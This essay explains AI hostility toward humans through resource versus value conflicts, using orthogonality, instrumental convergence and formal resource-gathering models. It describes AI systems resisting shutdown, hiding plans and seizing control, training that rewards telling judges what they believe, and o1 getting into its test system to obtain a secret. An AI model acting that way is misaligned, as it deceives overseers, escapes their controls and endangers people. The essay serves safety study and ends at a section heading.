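# Resource Conflict and Ideological Conflict as Routes to AI Hostility Toward Humans

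## What it would mean for an AI to be hostile to humans

An advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might turn against humans for two main reasons. It might need the energy, land and matter that keep people alive for its own purposes, or its values might lead it to object to what humans are or do. The first is a resource conflict, and the second is a value conflict, or ideological conflict. Having enough resources for both sides would end the resource conflict but not the value conflict.

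Human societies have conflicts over both resources and ideology, often together. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) cites the economist Robin Hanson, who compares conflict between humans and machines to the ordinary conflict between generations. Old and young compete for resources, and the old often want to control the values of the young as well. The distinction matters because the two kinds of conflict have different remedies. A larger supply or a fair division can settle a dispute over land, but may do nothing to settle a dispute over how people ought to live.

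### Agents, goals and hostility

An agent is a system that chooses actions for the results it expects from them. In a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro similarly defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal or type of program (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* explains step by step how this works in a simple case, the chess computer Deep Blue. Deep Blue calculates where each possible move might lead and how the move would fit into a longer plan, and it favours moves that belong to plans ending in checkmate. In that sense it aims at checkmate, though it doesn't crave checkmate as a hungry person craves food. When applied to an AI, words like "want", "value" and "object to" need only describe which outcomes its choices favour.

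A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* gives the example of a distance runner whose final goal is to complete a marathon, and whose instrumental goals include buying new trainers and building up stamina. An agent will readily drop an instrumental goal when it finds a better means, as the runner would if somebody lent them a pair of shoes, but it won't drop a final goal for that reason. This explains much of the difference between resource conflict and ideological conflict.

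Alignment is the work of getting an AI's goals to match what people intend. It is hard partly because developers do not write a modern system's goals by hand. They train it by trial and error, rewarding the behaviour they like, and Cold Takes describes how this can reward the wrong behaviour. If a human judge marks an AI's answers and is wrong about some of the questions, an AI that works out what the judge believes and answers accordingly will score higher overall than one that answers truthfully, so the training favours it. The resulting gap between the AI's final goals and those of humans is called value divergence. Divergence need not produce conflict. A program whose only goal was to compose chess problems would differ greatly from humans but might never get in anyone's way.

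A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent far better than any human at reasoning from ends to means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" in this sense in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), roughly equating it with skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The definition does not require wisdom, good character or consciousness. Muehlhauser and Bostrom point out that a machine without any inner life could still become far more able than humans to steer the future towards its goals.

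Hostility means acting against human survival or interests, either as an end or as a means to something else. An AI that cleared a town to make room for solar panels would be hostile, even if its only goal was to get electricity. If a programming error caused an AI to black out the town, that would not be hostility, however severe the damage.

The definition leaves out anger and hatred because the harm does not depend on them. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI keeps the robot out of the path of a truck because a wrecked robot could not fetch the coffee, and it needs no survival instinct to do this. Evolution got animals to avoid such dangers by giving them a fear of death. Greed and aggression are likewise one way to get an agent to gather resources, but an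 AI could do so by plain calculation, much as a chess program beats its opponent without feeling competitive. Muehlhauser and Bostrom quote Yudkowsky's line that such an AI "does not love you, nor does it hate you", but has other uses for your atoms.

Human intuition is a poor guide to an AI's motives. Bostrom observes that even an intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring, and perhaps loyalty to its group if its species were social. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. It might have no grudge against humans, but it might also lack the sympathy and concern for reputation that restrain people from harming each other.

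### Two theses about goals

Bostrom put forward two theses about the goals of machines that nobody has built yet, and most later writers on the subject either build on them or attack them. The first is the orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. The search for a good plan works the same way whatever the plan is for, so a brilliant planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi forever. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid, and could rewrite itself, would probably not stay intelligent for long.

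Under Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at planning, a very clever AI could still fail to see that counting sand is pointless or that killing people is wrong. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be superb at planning, and that skill is what matters for predicting what he will do. Bostrom argues similarly that even if moral truths exist and move anyone who fully grasps them, a powerful planner might lack the faculty for grasping them. The argument shows that nothing in this concept of intelligence guarantees decency, but it does not show that intelligent agents lack decency in practice.

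Orthogonality is therefore a fairly modest thesis about what is possible. It allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare, which Bostrom thinks deliberate effort might achieve. He adds that a machine with a simple goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build. This separate claim about engineering is more doubtful today than in 2012, because developers now train their leading models on enormous quantities of human writing, and the models may learn some human values along with the language.

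The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. It goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-protection, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources. Omohundro's lecture gave the example of a chess robot that resists being switched off, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources, all for the sake of chess. Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive", noting that most people file a tax return because trouble follows if they don't, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His own version is also more guarded. It holds that some means would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide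 range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

If instrumental convergence holds, a resource conflict could arise from almost any final goal, including one that does not mention humans. A value conflict requires a final goal that humans themselves violate. The orthogonality thesis allows such goals but does not make them likely, so anyone who expects a value conflict has to explain where the goal would come from.

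### Four attitudes an AI might have to humans

Whether a conflict would endanger humanity depends on what humans are worth to the AI. Humans are expendable to an AI if, on balance, it loses nothing it cares about when they die or lose what they need to survive. People's treatment of animals includes everyday examples of all four attitudes an AI might have toward humans.

An AI might need humans, as farmers once needed working horses. Farmers with no fondness for horses still fed and stabled them for ploughing until tractors took over the work. An AI that relied on people to run its power stations and make its chips would have a similar reason to keep them alive. That reason would weaken as the AI became able to keep producing without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Bostrom therefore warns against relying on an AI's need for humans. An AI whose goal was to calculate the digits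 of pi might cooperate with humans while that yielded the most digits, and turn on them as soon as it expected more from destroying them.

An AI might instead value humans for their own sake, much as some people pay to keep a pet horse that has never worked. Humans would not then become expendable just because they stopped being useful, though their safety would depend on how much the AI cared about them and on what else it wanted. They might still dislike the position. Owners decide where a pet lives and whether it breeds, and an AI could similarly value human survival while giving little weight to human freedom.

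An AI is indifferent to humans if it gives no weight, for or against, to what happens to them. A builder has this attitude towards the ants on a building site. The builder has nothing against the ants and wouldn't go out of the way to harm them, but doesn't consider moving the foundation to save their nest. An indifferent AI would likewise have no reason to harm humans unless leaving them alone hindered its goals, but then even a slight hindrance would be reason enough.

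The last possibility is that the AI sees the presence of humans as bad and so has a reason to remove them, as a householder does with rats. The builder, by contrast, stops thinking about ants once the house is up. Some householders object to rats only because they eat the grain, while others would object even if the rats ate nothing. An AI could likewise object to humans because they interfere with its other goals or because it disvalues their presence in itself, and only the second would be a value conflict. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe the first. A superintelligence that wanted the resources humans depend on would realise that humans object to losing them and might try to stop it, so it would class humans as a threat. It could start out indifferent to humans and come to want them removed without any change in its final goals.

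Real cases could mix the four. An AI might need the engineers at a power station, be indifferent to most other people, and regard the officials authorized to shut it down as obstacles.

It is an open question which attitude a powerful AI would be likely to have. AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* illustrates the worry with Peelie, an imaginary robot that cares only about peeling oranges and sees reasons to gather money and knives, hide its plans and eventually seize control of the country. A reader asked why Peelie could not also have the goal of not harming humans. Neither thesis rules this out. Another comment in the same discussion argued that the threat is considerably smaller if a typical superintelligence would place significant value on humans.

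### What AI agents can do in late 2026

No superintelligence exists, but AI agents do, and they have become much more capable within the past year. Anthropic, a leading developer, released its newest models in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in testing before the release, the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

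A common measure of the difficulty of tasks an AI agent can complete is the time horizon, devised by the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by the time a human expert would need for a task. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, but this does not mean it can run unsupervised for two hours. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now have a horizon of about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

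Those tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and performance is less consistent on other tasks. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. That average includes success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came much closer to the required standard than those of a year before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real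 tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Today's agents also depend on human workers for chips and electricity. Claims about an AI that could take land and energy by force, or do without people altogether, therefore concern future systems. Researchers can already test how existing models behave when someone threatens to replace them or gives them a goal that conflicts with their users' wishes, so claims about that behavior concern present systems.

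## How to tell conflict over resources from conflict over values

We can tell whether a conflict between people, or between people and an AI, is over resources or values by asking whether it would end if the resources were plentiful. A householder who objects to rats only because they eat the grain sets the same traps as one who would object to them anyway, so their behaviour doesn't show why they object. But if the granary were full, only the first would stop minding the rats.

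### The plenty test

Two parties are in conflict when no possible outcome is best for both of them. Conflict in this sense is about what they want, and it need not end in hostility. People in conflict often trade, go to court or put up with each other.

A resource conflict exists because two parties want the same scarce thing, and it would end if there were enough for both. The scarce thing may be energy, land, matter, computer time or control of a machine. A value conflict exists because one party's final goals oppose what the other is or does, and it persists even when resources are plentiful. Only one party needs to have such a goal, so a village that would happily ignore its neighbours is still in a value conflict with them if they think its religion offends God.

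In the plenty test, we hold both parties' final goals fixed and imagine that the supply of whatever they are contending for grows until each has all it can use. If some outcome would then be best for both, their conflict was over resources. If not, at least part of it was over something else. For example, two villages that quarrel over a shared well in a drought will make peace in a wet year if water was all they quarrelled about.

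The test works poorly for insatiable goals, because no supply of resources would ever be enough. An AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, for example, could always use more energy. In such cases, it helps to imagine instead that the two parties live so far apart that neither can reach the other or anything the other uses. The AI calculating pi would not care what humans did at that distance, but an AI whose final goal was that nobody anywhere should eat meat would still want the distant humans to stop.

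Distance is an imperfect substitute for plenty in this test, because it can also settle some value conflicts. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which most citizens are so prejudiced against a minority that they find "even the knowledge of its presence" disagreeable. Extra land would not satisfy these citizens, but exiling the minority might, if they objected only to its presence in their country and not to its existence.

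### A model with two parties

A small model makes the distinction more exact. Give each party a utility, meaning a number that is higher for outcomes the party prefers. For the AI it has two parts:

AI's utility = value of the AI's own share of resources + *k* × humans' condition

The humans' condition is whatever the AI cares about in them, such as how many are alive or how often they do something it dislikes, and *k* is the weight the AI gives to it. *k* is zero if the AI is indifferent to humans, positive if it values them for their own sake, and negative if it objects to them. If the AI merely needs humans, *k* is still zero, because their usefulness already counts towards the value of its own share. Humans have a utility of the same form, with the AI's condition in the second part and a *k* of their own.

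Suppose the AI and the humans both want as many people as possible to have enough food, and neither cares who grows it. They have ten units of farmland, and each side can feed one person per unit. Each gives the other's harvest the same weight as its own, so *k* is 1 for both. Every division of the land scores 10 for both sides, so they have no reason to fight over it. If the AI learned to feed three people per unit, both sides would prefer that it farm all ten units and feed 30 people, so the humans would willingly hand over their land.

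Shared goals bring harmony here because they are impartial. According to an old story, King Francis I of France pledged to want whatever his "brother," the Emperor Charles V, wanted. Charles wanted Milan. Although the two men expressed their wishes in the same words, each wanted to rule the city himself. Suppose Milan is worth 10 to whichever ruler holds it and neither cares how the other fares, so *k* is zero for both. The possible scores are 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or perhaps 5 and 5 if they divide the city, and no outcome is best for both. This was a resource conflict because a second Milan, though impossible to produce, would have given each of them 10.

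Giving an AI the same goal as a human can put the two in conflict. If developers gave an AI an ambitious politician's goal of having as much power as possible for oneself, the AI and the politician would be rivals, because each would want the power for itself.

But very different goals can coexist. Suppose the AI wants only digits of pi and runs on ten units of sunlight collected close to the Sun, where nobody lives, while humans want only the food from ten units of farmland. Both have a *k* of zero. Neither side has any use for the other's resource, so each can score 10, the most it could want. Now suppose that both depend on one power station with an output of ten units, and that either could use all of it. Their scores can no longer add up to more than 10, so they are in conflict. Raising the output to 20 ends the conflict without changing either side's goals.

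The example becomes a value conflict if the output stays at 20, so that the AI has all the power it can turn into digits and humans have all they can use, but the AI objects to bullfighting. Humans hold four bullfights a year, and the AI's *k* is minus 1 for each. The AI scores 10 for its power and loses 4 for the bullfights, leaving 6. If it used one unit of power to prevent them, it would score 9, but the humans, who get one point of enjoyment from each bullfight, would drop from 14 to 10. With an output of 200, the AI could prevent the bullfights with spare power and score 10, but the humans would still drop to 10. No amount of power would allow both the AI's best score of 10 and the humans' best score of 14. The arithmetic would be the same if the AI objected to human beings themselves, with the number of people replacing the number of bullfights, except that the humans would lose everything.

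Different values alone therefore don't produce conflict. If *k* is zero on both sides and the two parties have no use for the same resources, each can have everything it wants, however strange its goals seem to the other. Conflict begins only when both want the same scarce thing or at least one has a preference about the other. If instrumental convergence holds, parties with different goals may often need the same resources in practice.

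A conflict can also be over both resources and values. If the AI that objects to bullfighting also had to share ten units of electricity, generating more would resolve the dispute over electricity but not the one over bullfighting.

### Preferences about how other people live

Philosophers and economists have studied the second part of the utility formula for decades because it causes problems for theories about what a society should do. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Chang quotes his example of a state law school that excludes black students. One white applicant might favour the rule out of a personal preference, because it improves his own chance of getting in. Another might favour it out of an external preference, because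 he has contempt for black people and disapproves of mixing. Both might vote for the same policy. If the school expanded until it could take every applicant, the first would no longer have that reason to support segregation, but the second would support it as before.

External preferences can also be affectionate. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, Dworkin imagines a community where many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. They wish nobody harm, but everyone else would get less if they had their way. An AI devoted to one person or one country could harm the rest of humanity in the same way, with a positive *k* for the people it favours and a *k* of zero for everyone else. Abundant resources might solve that problem if the AI only wanted its favourites to be well supplied.

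A larger supply would not solve the problem in Dworkin's other example, a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled and Jews to have fewer, just because of who they are. The Nazi wants a gap between the two groups, so a larger supply cannot satisfy him if everyone shares in it. Dworkin used the example to argue that a government which tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible should not count such preferences. His argument is about justice, and an AI with these preferences might act on them whether or not a government should count them.

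Chang points out that if "good" includes the satisfaction of external preferences, then Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences fails, because every external preference is also a personal one. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have meant something narrower by "good", perhaps limited to a person's own physical experiences. The distinction between resource and value conflict faces the same objection. Someone could describe an AI that hates humans as wanting a scarce resource, namely planets without humans, and then every value conflict would become a resource conflict. To prevent this, a resource has to be something that one can describe without mentioning the other party, which is possible for sunlight or Milan but not for a human-free planet.

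In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that preferences about other people can be very disruptive. He argued that society should let you sleep on your back or your belly as you please, even if a majority is "nosey enough to feel that you must sleep on your back". He then proved that this minimal liberty can clash with the principle that one outcome is better than another if everybody prefers it (the Pareto principle).

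Chang describes Sen's best-known example, which involves a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would rather the prude read it, because he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. If what each man reads is his own business, it is better for the lewd man to read the book than for nobody to, and better for nobody to read it than for the prude to. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so by the Pareto principle that is better too. Every outcome is therefore worse than one of the others.

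The puzzle disappears if each man cares only about his own reading. The lewd man then reads the book, the prude does not, and both get the outcome they most prefer. A second copy would not resolve the puzzle, because the prude would still want the lewd man not to read the book. The conflict was therefore over values, even though there was a single copy that only one of them could have.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied to Sen that people may trade their rights. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd man promised not to, and both would prefer this to each deciding for himself whether to read it. Sen answered that the lewd man might have no way to make sure the prude read it, and that either man might refuse the deal because he believed in minding his own business. Chang sides with Gibbard, arguing that a trade can be good for both people even when it is hard to enforce. Chang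 seems right that such a trade can be good, but whether humans and an AI could keep a bargain would depend heavily on enforcement. The trade would also leave the two men's preferences unchanged, so the prude would still rather that nobody read the book.

### Selfish and universalist aliens

People who speculate about extraterrestrials also ask why a powerful, unfamiliar mind would harm humans, and one of their answers is close to the distinction between resource and value conflict. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) divide aliens that would harm us on purpose into two types. Selfish aliens value only their own lives, welfare and so on. Universalist aliens value something like life or happiness equally wherever it occurs.

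Even universalists might destroy humanity, because they could produce more of what they value with the resources humans use. Suppose there are ten units of land, of which humans hold four and aliens six, and that each unit supports one human life or three alien lives. With the land divided, there are 22 lives. If the aliens take everything, there are 30, which they count as an improvement despite the loss of the four humans. The conflict exists because humans are not impartial about their own survival. If they were as impartial as the aliens, both sides would prefer the outcome with 30 lives, just as they agreed on the best use of the farmland.

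This makes the universalists' attack a resource conflict, since they would have no reason to evict humans if there were room for every life they could create. The division between selfish and universalist aliens is therefore different from the division between resource and value conflict. Baum and colleagues count a desire to convert humans to an alien religion as selfish, though no amount of land would satisfy it. They also mention people who value ecosystems and have argued that it would be better if humanity did not exist. That conflict is over resources if these people mind only that farms take up space where forests could grow, and over values if they would object to felling a forest even on a planet with forests to spare.

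The paper doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are, and it warns against treating a long list of harmful ones as evidence that contact would be harmful. Its universalists are still a useful warning about AI. Many people would be pleased to learn that an AI cared impartially about all sentient beings, but such an AI might conclude that other beings could make better use of the Earth.

Social psychologists who study prejudice make a similar distinction between realistic threats, which endanger a group's safety, wealth or power, and symbolic threats, which endanger its beliefs and way of life. Someone who fears losing a job to immigrants sees a realistic threat, while someone who fears that the national language will die out sees a symbolic one. Both people worry about their own group, but a value conflict can arise without such a worry, because an AI could object to how humans live even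 if they had no influence on it.

### Is fear a third kind of conflict?

In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation.

Competition is another name for resource conflict. Hobbes describes two men who "desire the same thing, which nevertheless they cannot both enjoy" and so become enemies.

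Conflict over glory is closer to conflict over values, although it may involve no ideology. Hobbes says that people who seek glory will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", or any other sign that others undervalue them. Esteem is a state of other people's minds, so one cannot describe it without mentioning them, and land would not make up for its absence. But reputation can also be a means to something else. Hobbes notes that a man who hurts those who show him contempt gets more respect from everybody who hears about it. An AI that retaliated against insults only to discourage attacks would be seeking safety, and would have no final goal concerning what humans thought of it.

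Conflict from diffidence, or fear of being attacked, fits neither definition. An AI and humans might each have all the energy they can use and no objection to the other, but neither could be sure of this. Each might then attack first because it expects the other to. Their conflict would continue despite the abundance, even though neither side's final goals opposed the other. A conflict that persists when resources are plentiful is therefore not necessarily about values. One also has to ask whether the two sides would still fight if each knew what the other wanted and knew that it was safe from attack.

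Fear of another party comes from a possible conflict over resources or values. An AI would fear humans because they might want its hardware or disapprove of its goals, and humans would fear the AI because it might want their land or disapprove of them. Hobbes likewise explains that people who would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" have to seek more power because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest. A party can also act from fear on somebody else's behalf. Baum and colleagues suggest that aliens who valued civilizations might destroy ours early, while it was still easy, if they expected it to expand and wipe out others.

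Resource conflict and value conflict cover what the parties might ultimately want from each other, but not everything that could make them fight. Fear can start a war even when the conflict is small, or when the parties wrongly suspect one.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an AI whose goal is to calculate pi resists when its operators try to switch it off. On the AI's side, this is a resource conflict, because both sides want to decide whether the machine runs and only one can. If the operators offered a second machine on which the calculation could continue undisturbed, the AI would have no reason to defend the first, provided that it wanted the digits and did not care which machine produced them. The two sides are not competing for electricity, so an offer of more electricity would not end the AI's resistance, and that failure could make the conflict look like one over values.

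If the operators only needed the machine for other work, the offer to move the AI to another machine would suit them too. If they wanted to stop the AI because they disapproved of what it was doing, moving it would not help, and the humans would be the source of a value conflict. An AI can therefore be in a value conflict even if none of its final goals concern people.

An AI might also want the Earth itself as a site, which would be a resource conflict. Baum and colleagues recall the aliens in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who demolish the planet to make way for a hyperspace bypass. The aliens want a location, and they could have left the Earth alone if another route had served equally well. Similarly, an AI might want the Earth for its existing mines, factories and power stations, in which case an equally well equipped planet would do instead.

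The conflict is harder to classify if the AI's final goal requires Earth in particular, for example because it wants to cover the planet with a monument. No other planet would do, but the AI would not object to humans living elsewhere, so the conflict is still over a resource. If it wanted humans off Earth because it thought they spoiled the landscape, the conflict would be over values, even if it was content for them to live on Mars. The difference might not matter much to the people who had to leave. The common view that resource conflicts are easier to settle depends on someone being able to increase the supply, which nobody can do when the resource is Earth itself.

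The last case is an AI that resents how humans have treated it. This resentment may be only a tendency to act against those who have made the AI work, altered its goals or deleted its copies. If the AI wants this treatment to stop, the conflict is over a scarce resource, control of the AI's labour and program, and would end if humans could get the same work done another way and let the AI go. If the AI wants retribution for past treatment, the conflict is over values, because neither freedom nor any quantity of resources would remove the motive. An AI might also punish past mistreatment to deter more of it, which would be a case of Hobbes's diffidence.

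A real grievance would probably mix all of these. Dworkin found the same problem when he considered why people object to pornographic advertisements in the street. Their motives combine personal taste, hopes for their children and moral disapproval of their neighbours, and he doubted that ordinary words for motives were precise enough to separate them. The plenty test can be applied without those words because it depends only on what the parties would prefer under different conditions. But if an AI has never been in those conditions, its preferences may be just as hard to find out.

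## Why an AI with almost any goal might take what humans need

Several writers argue that we can expect a resource conflict with an AI even without knowing its preferences, which may be hard to discover. They think an AI with almost any goal would have a use for the energy, land and matter that keep people alive, and would take them unless its goals gave it a reason not to.

The argument has five premises:

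1. The AI has an insatiable goal.
2. Matter and energy help with that goal.
3. What humans live on is part of the useful matter and energy.
4. The AI would gain more by taking it than the taking would cost.
5. The AI's goal gives no weight to what happens to humans.

If all five premises hold, the AI takes what humans need to survive. For example, an AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi can compute more of them with more electricity. Farmland is a good site for solar panels, which soon generate more energy than it took to make them, and a famine would not affect the digits. Anyone who expects such an AI to leave people alone has to say which premise is false.

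### A model of an AI that gathers resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into regions, which might include the surface of the Earth and the asteroid belt. At each step the AI shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and its actions may change the region, use resources up or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource too, since a furnace allows actions that coal alone does not. When the AI stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores:

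AI's utility = *U*₁(state of region 1) + *U*₂(state of region 2) + … + *U*ₙ(state of region *n*)

The AI follows whichever plan gives the highest total score. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. Anything it does there is then meant to raise the score of another region.

The proofs use three more definitions. A null action is one that produces no new resources, such as doing nothing or spending fuel to carve a statue. A cheap lunch is a plan for a single region that returns all the resources it uses and eventually produces extra. The paper's example is building solar panels, which takes energy but later generates more than it took. A cheap lunch is compatible with the AI's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave idle.

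Suppose the AI has a plan that takes nothing from the region where humans live, and a compatible cheap lunch exists there. Lemma 1 shows that the AI can add the lunch to its plan without lowering the plan's score. The lunch borrows only idle resources and returns them, so the AI can still do everything it planned elsewhere. The lunch may leave the human region in a very different state, but an AI that is indifferent to that region gives both states the same score. Theorem 1 follows. If the original plan was the best available, the plan with the lunch is equally good, so at least one of the best plans takes resources from the human region.

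The AI could still choose the equally good plan that leaves humans alone, but Theorem 2 rules this out if resources gained from the human region would make possible a plan elsewhere that scores higher than anything the AI could achieve without them. Theorem 3 covers an AI that cares about the human region to a limited degree. Let Δ be the gap between its scores for the best and worst states of that region. If using the region's resources elsewhere would gain the AI more than Δ, it still takes resources from the region. For example, an AI that would lose at most 2 points from the ruin of the Earth would accept that loss to gain 3 points in the asteroid belt.

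Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that the mathematics is not difficult. The theorems are useful because they make clear what the conclusion depends on. They prove only that the AI will do something productive in the human region, which could be as mild as putting one solar panel in the Sahara. A catastrophe follows only if the AI keeps finding that doing more there would help. The model also assumes that the AI scores only the final state, so a slow plan is as good as a fast one with the same result, and that the AI always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could plan perfectly, but they expect a powerful enough imperfect planner to strip the same regions if it could work out how.

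### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universe where each region is a row of positions that each hold a 0, a 1 or an X. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the position into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score for a region is the number of 1s there, multiplied by a weight for how much it cares about that region.

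They prove that if the AI gives the human region a weight of zero, and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the human region has positions, every best plan burns all or all but one of the positions in the human region.

In a small example, the human region starts as 1010, and the humans want it to stay that way. The AI's own region starts as 0000 and has a weight of 1. The table shows the AI's best result under different conditions.

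| AI's weight on the human region | Human region at the end | AI's region at the end | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, and it cannot touch the human region | 1010 | 11XX | 2 |
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 0.1 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| 2 | 1111 | 1XXX | 9 |

If the AI has to leave the human region alone, it burns two of its own positions to fill the other two. If it burns the human region instead, it doubles its score. Giving each 1 in the human region a weight of 0.1 doesn't change the AI's choice, because keeping the humans' two 1s would earn it 0.2 points but leave it one point short in its own region.

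With a weight of 2, the AI cares twice as much about the human region as about its own. It burns most of its own region and uses the energy to fill the human region with 1s, so the humans still lose the pattern they wanted. The AI's concern for a place does not protect the people there unless it wants roughly what they want for that place. Similarly, a gardener who loves a meadow may dig it up to plant roses, destroying the habitat of the beetles that live there.

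The plenty test from earlier separates these cases. With four units of spare energy, the indifferent AI could fill its own region without touching the humans' region. The AI with a weight of 2 would still overwrite the humans' region, because it wants the 0s gone. More energy would not settle that dispute, because it is about what the region should be like.

The Bit Universe understates how much an AI's caring about humans can protect them, because its AI can only value 1s. The general model allows an AI that values the exact pattern 1010. If leaving that pattern intact is worth 3 points to the AI, it scores 5 by leaving the humans alone and 4 by burning their region, so it leaves them alone.

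### Would the AI always want more?

Many human wants can be fully satisfied. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but people at the surface don't hoard oxygen. If all of an AI's goals were like this, it might take what it needed and stop.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI would probably have many goals, and that one insatiable goal would be enough to keep it from ever being satisfied. A person's need for oxygen is easily met, but a person who also wants to improve the world never runs out of things to do. Even a goal that sounds easy to satisfy may not be. An AI that only wanted a certain car to be red could spend energy checking that it was still red and defending it against anyone who might paint it blue.

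The logic is sound, but the extra gains may be tiny. Once the car has a thousand guards, another guard adds almost nothing to its safety. An AI would take farmland for another guard only if it expected to lose even less by doing so, counting the risk of a fight with the farmers. Even a weak preference for sparing humans might be enough to stop an AI that would otherwise take the Earth for a little more security.

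An AI whose goals can be satisfied could also do great damage while pursuing them. The supplement points out that an AI content with a few solar systems would still have to start on Earth, where it would build its first mines and factories.

Yudkowsky gives another reply in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that went to live in the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies make money from AIs that persist with hard problems, so the market selects for persistence. His example is a 2024 hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to steal secret text from a target that had failed to start. The model got into the system running the test and started a new copy of the target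 with instructions to print out the text.

This shows persistence at a task, which can end when the task is done, unlike the pursuit of an insatiable goal. o1 got its text without trying to acquire a power station, and a company would count an AI that seized one as a failure. Yudkowsky's reply is more persuasive about the whole industry than about any single product. If dozens of companies keep building more ambitious systems, one of them may eventually build an AI with an insatiable goal, and AIs with limited goals would protect people only if they could restrain it.

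He also argues that a lazy AI might build a tireless one. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same online supplement, gives the example of someone who hates work and could create a servant to do it all. Even someone who doesn't strongly dislike work might find building the servant as easy as any other way to get the job done. Similarly, an AI that accepts any good-enough plan could settle on building a tireless AI.

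But such an AI could equally accept a plan with no servant in it. Laziness doesn't rule out the dangerous choice, and that is a serious weakness over thousands of tasks, but the argument doesn't show that a lazy AI would favour that choice. An AI that disliked trouble might avoid creating a powerful servant that could turn on it. The supplement also predicts that training an AI to be lazy would produce only a "surface patch" that would fail as the AI became more capable, but it offers no experimental evidence for this.

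Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers may be able to keep some AIs cooperative by giving them things they want that take few resources to provide, but that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. Satiable goals may therefore make AIs somewhat safer while they are weak. Yudkowsky's arguments give good reason not to rely on such goals once AIs are much more powerful, though the arguments fall well short of proving that a superintelligence would always want more.

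### Do resources help with almost any goal?

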